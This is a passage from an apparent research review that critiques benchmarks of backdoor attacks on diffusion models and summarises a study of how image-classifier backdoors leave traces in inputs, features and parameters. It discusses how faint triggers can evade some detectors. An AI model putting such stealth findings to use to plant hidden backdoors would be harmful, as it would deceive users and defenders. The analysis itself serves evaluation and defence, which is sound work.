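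TrojDiff's MSE is also odd because it stays at 0.07 whether the poison rate is 10% or 90%, and with two different samplers, although the TrojDiff paper reported errors thousands of times smaller for a single-image target. A constant error seems more likely to come from a mismatch in how the benchmark scales or compares images than from an attack that sometimes fails. TrojDiff adds poisoned images to the dataset instead of altering existing ones, which Lin and colleagues suggest may be why the poison rate hardly affects it. It was also trained for 500 epochs, compared with 50 for BadDiffusion.

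How the attacks rank also depends on the poison rate. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion use the same grey box, and BadDiffusion has the lower error at 10% while VillanDiffusion does at 30%. At 30%, however, both errors are below 0.00003, so the difference has no practical meaning.

Comparing attacks after equal training can be unfair if the training is too short. On CelebA-HQ faces, Lin and colleagues trained VillanDiffusion for 50 epochs at a 50% poison rate, with glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target. The MSE was 0.35, nearly as high as for a clean model. Chou and colleagues had succeeded with the same kind of trigger and target at that poison rate, but they trained for 30 times as many epochs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their high-resolution attacks may need more training.

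The test of other samplers has a similar problem. The benchmark trained VillanDiffusion for samplers that add fresh noise, then tested it with samplers that don't, and the MSE rose from 0.03 to 0.14. This doesn't show how well the attack would work if it were trained for the samplers used in the test.

BackdoorDM's coverage is also too narrow to rank trigger types. Five of its nine attacks target text-to-image generation, none places a trigger directly in a compressed latent or in internal features, and the benchmark doesn't cover photographs submitted for editing. Lin and colleagues measure the attack's success, the quality of normal output and the resources the attack requires, but not how visible each trigger is. They report that TERD caught every input containing one of the three visible triggers, but give no TERD result for the faint one and no false-activation rate for the noise triggers.

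### Stealth in inputs, features and parameters

Evading one or two defences is a poor measure of overall stealth, because a backdoor can leave traces in several places. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured these traces for ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers. They used four datasets and three architectures, though most results come from ResNet18.

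They look for measurable traces, which they call footprints, in three places. Input measures record how much the trigger changes the picture. Feature measures record whether triggered and clean pictures form separate groups in the network's internal representations. Parameter measures record whether the backdoor depends on a few unusually influential or trigger-sensitive channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same kind of pattern).

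Tajalli and colleagues then checked whether the measures ranked the attacks in the same order. A rank correlation of +1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation within a dataset |
|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 |
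| Input with feature | −0.09 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 |

Attacks that leave a small footprint in one place often leave a large one in another, so a trigger that barely changes the picture is almost no evidence that the backdoor is well hidden inside the network. No attack had the smallest footprint in all three places, even after Tajalli and colleagues excluded those with an attack success rate (ASR) below 60% or 80%.

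BadNets and BppAttack are especially relevant to comparing visible and hidden triggers. BadNets adds a visible patch, while BppAttack slightly changes the colours across the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, BppAttack's mean squared change to the pixels was about 30 times smaller than BadNets'. But at a 5% poison rate, BppAttack left larger footprints on two standard parameter measures, on all four datasets. At lower poison rates, BadNets often left the larger footprints, but some of the BppAttack backdoors at those rates hardly worked.

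The correlations don't prove that making a trigger fainter causes a larger footprint inside the network. They are based on 76 backdoored models from only ten attacks, which differ in their training methods and in how much control the attacker has. The correlation of −0.28 is also weak. The evidence that the measures can't replace one another is much stronger than the evidence that hiding a trigger in one place exposes it elsewhere.

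Tajalli and colleagues also found that a trigger's visibility can depend on when someone measures it. For Narcissus on CIFAR-10, the largest pixel change was three times greater in the pictures that activate the backdoor than in the poisoned training pictures. An attack can therefore look faint in the training data but much less faint in the inputs.

The study tested only image classifiers, so applying its findings to diffusion models is an inference. A denoising network produces images instead of class labels, and its features change from one denoising step to the next. There is some direct evidence that diffusion backdoors also leave internal traces. Lin and colleagues found that BadDiffusion's trigger made some neurons in the first three convolutional layers much more active early in generation, and that the difference faded later. They plotted this activity for the three attacks with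 visible noise triggers but not for InviBackdoor, so it is unknown whether a faint trigger leaves a smaller trace.

### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would test visible and faint triggers in both pixels and latents, choose all of them by the same method, and repeat each run with several random seeds. For each trigger, it would report:

- ASR for a fixed image and for a whole class, with the matching rule and the number of test images.
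- The false-activation rate on clean inputs, using the same matching rule.
- The share of poisoned training samples and the number of epochs needed to reach a set ASR, such as 90%.
- The change in FID from a clean model that had the same amount of extra training.
- The trigger's total size relative to the noise, and how often people notice it in whatever they would normally see.
- Detection and false-alarm rates for tests of the input, the features and the parameters, measured on backdoors with similar ASRs.
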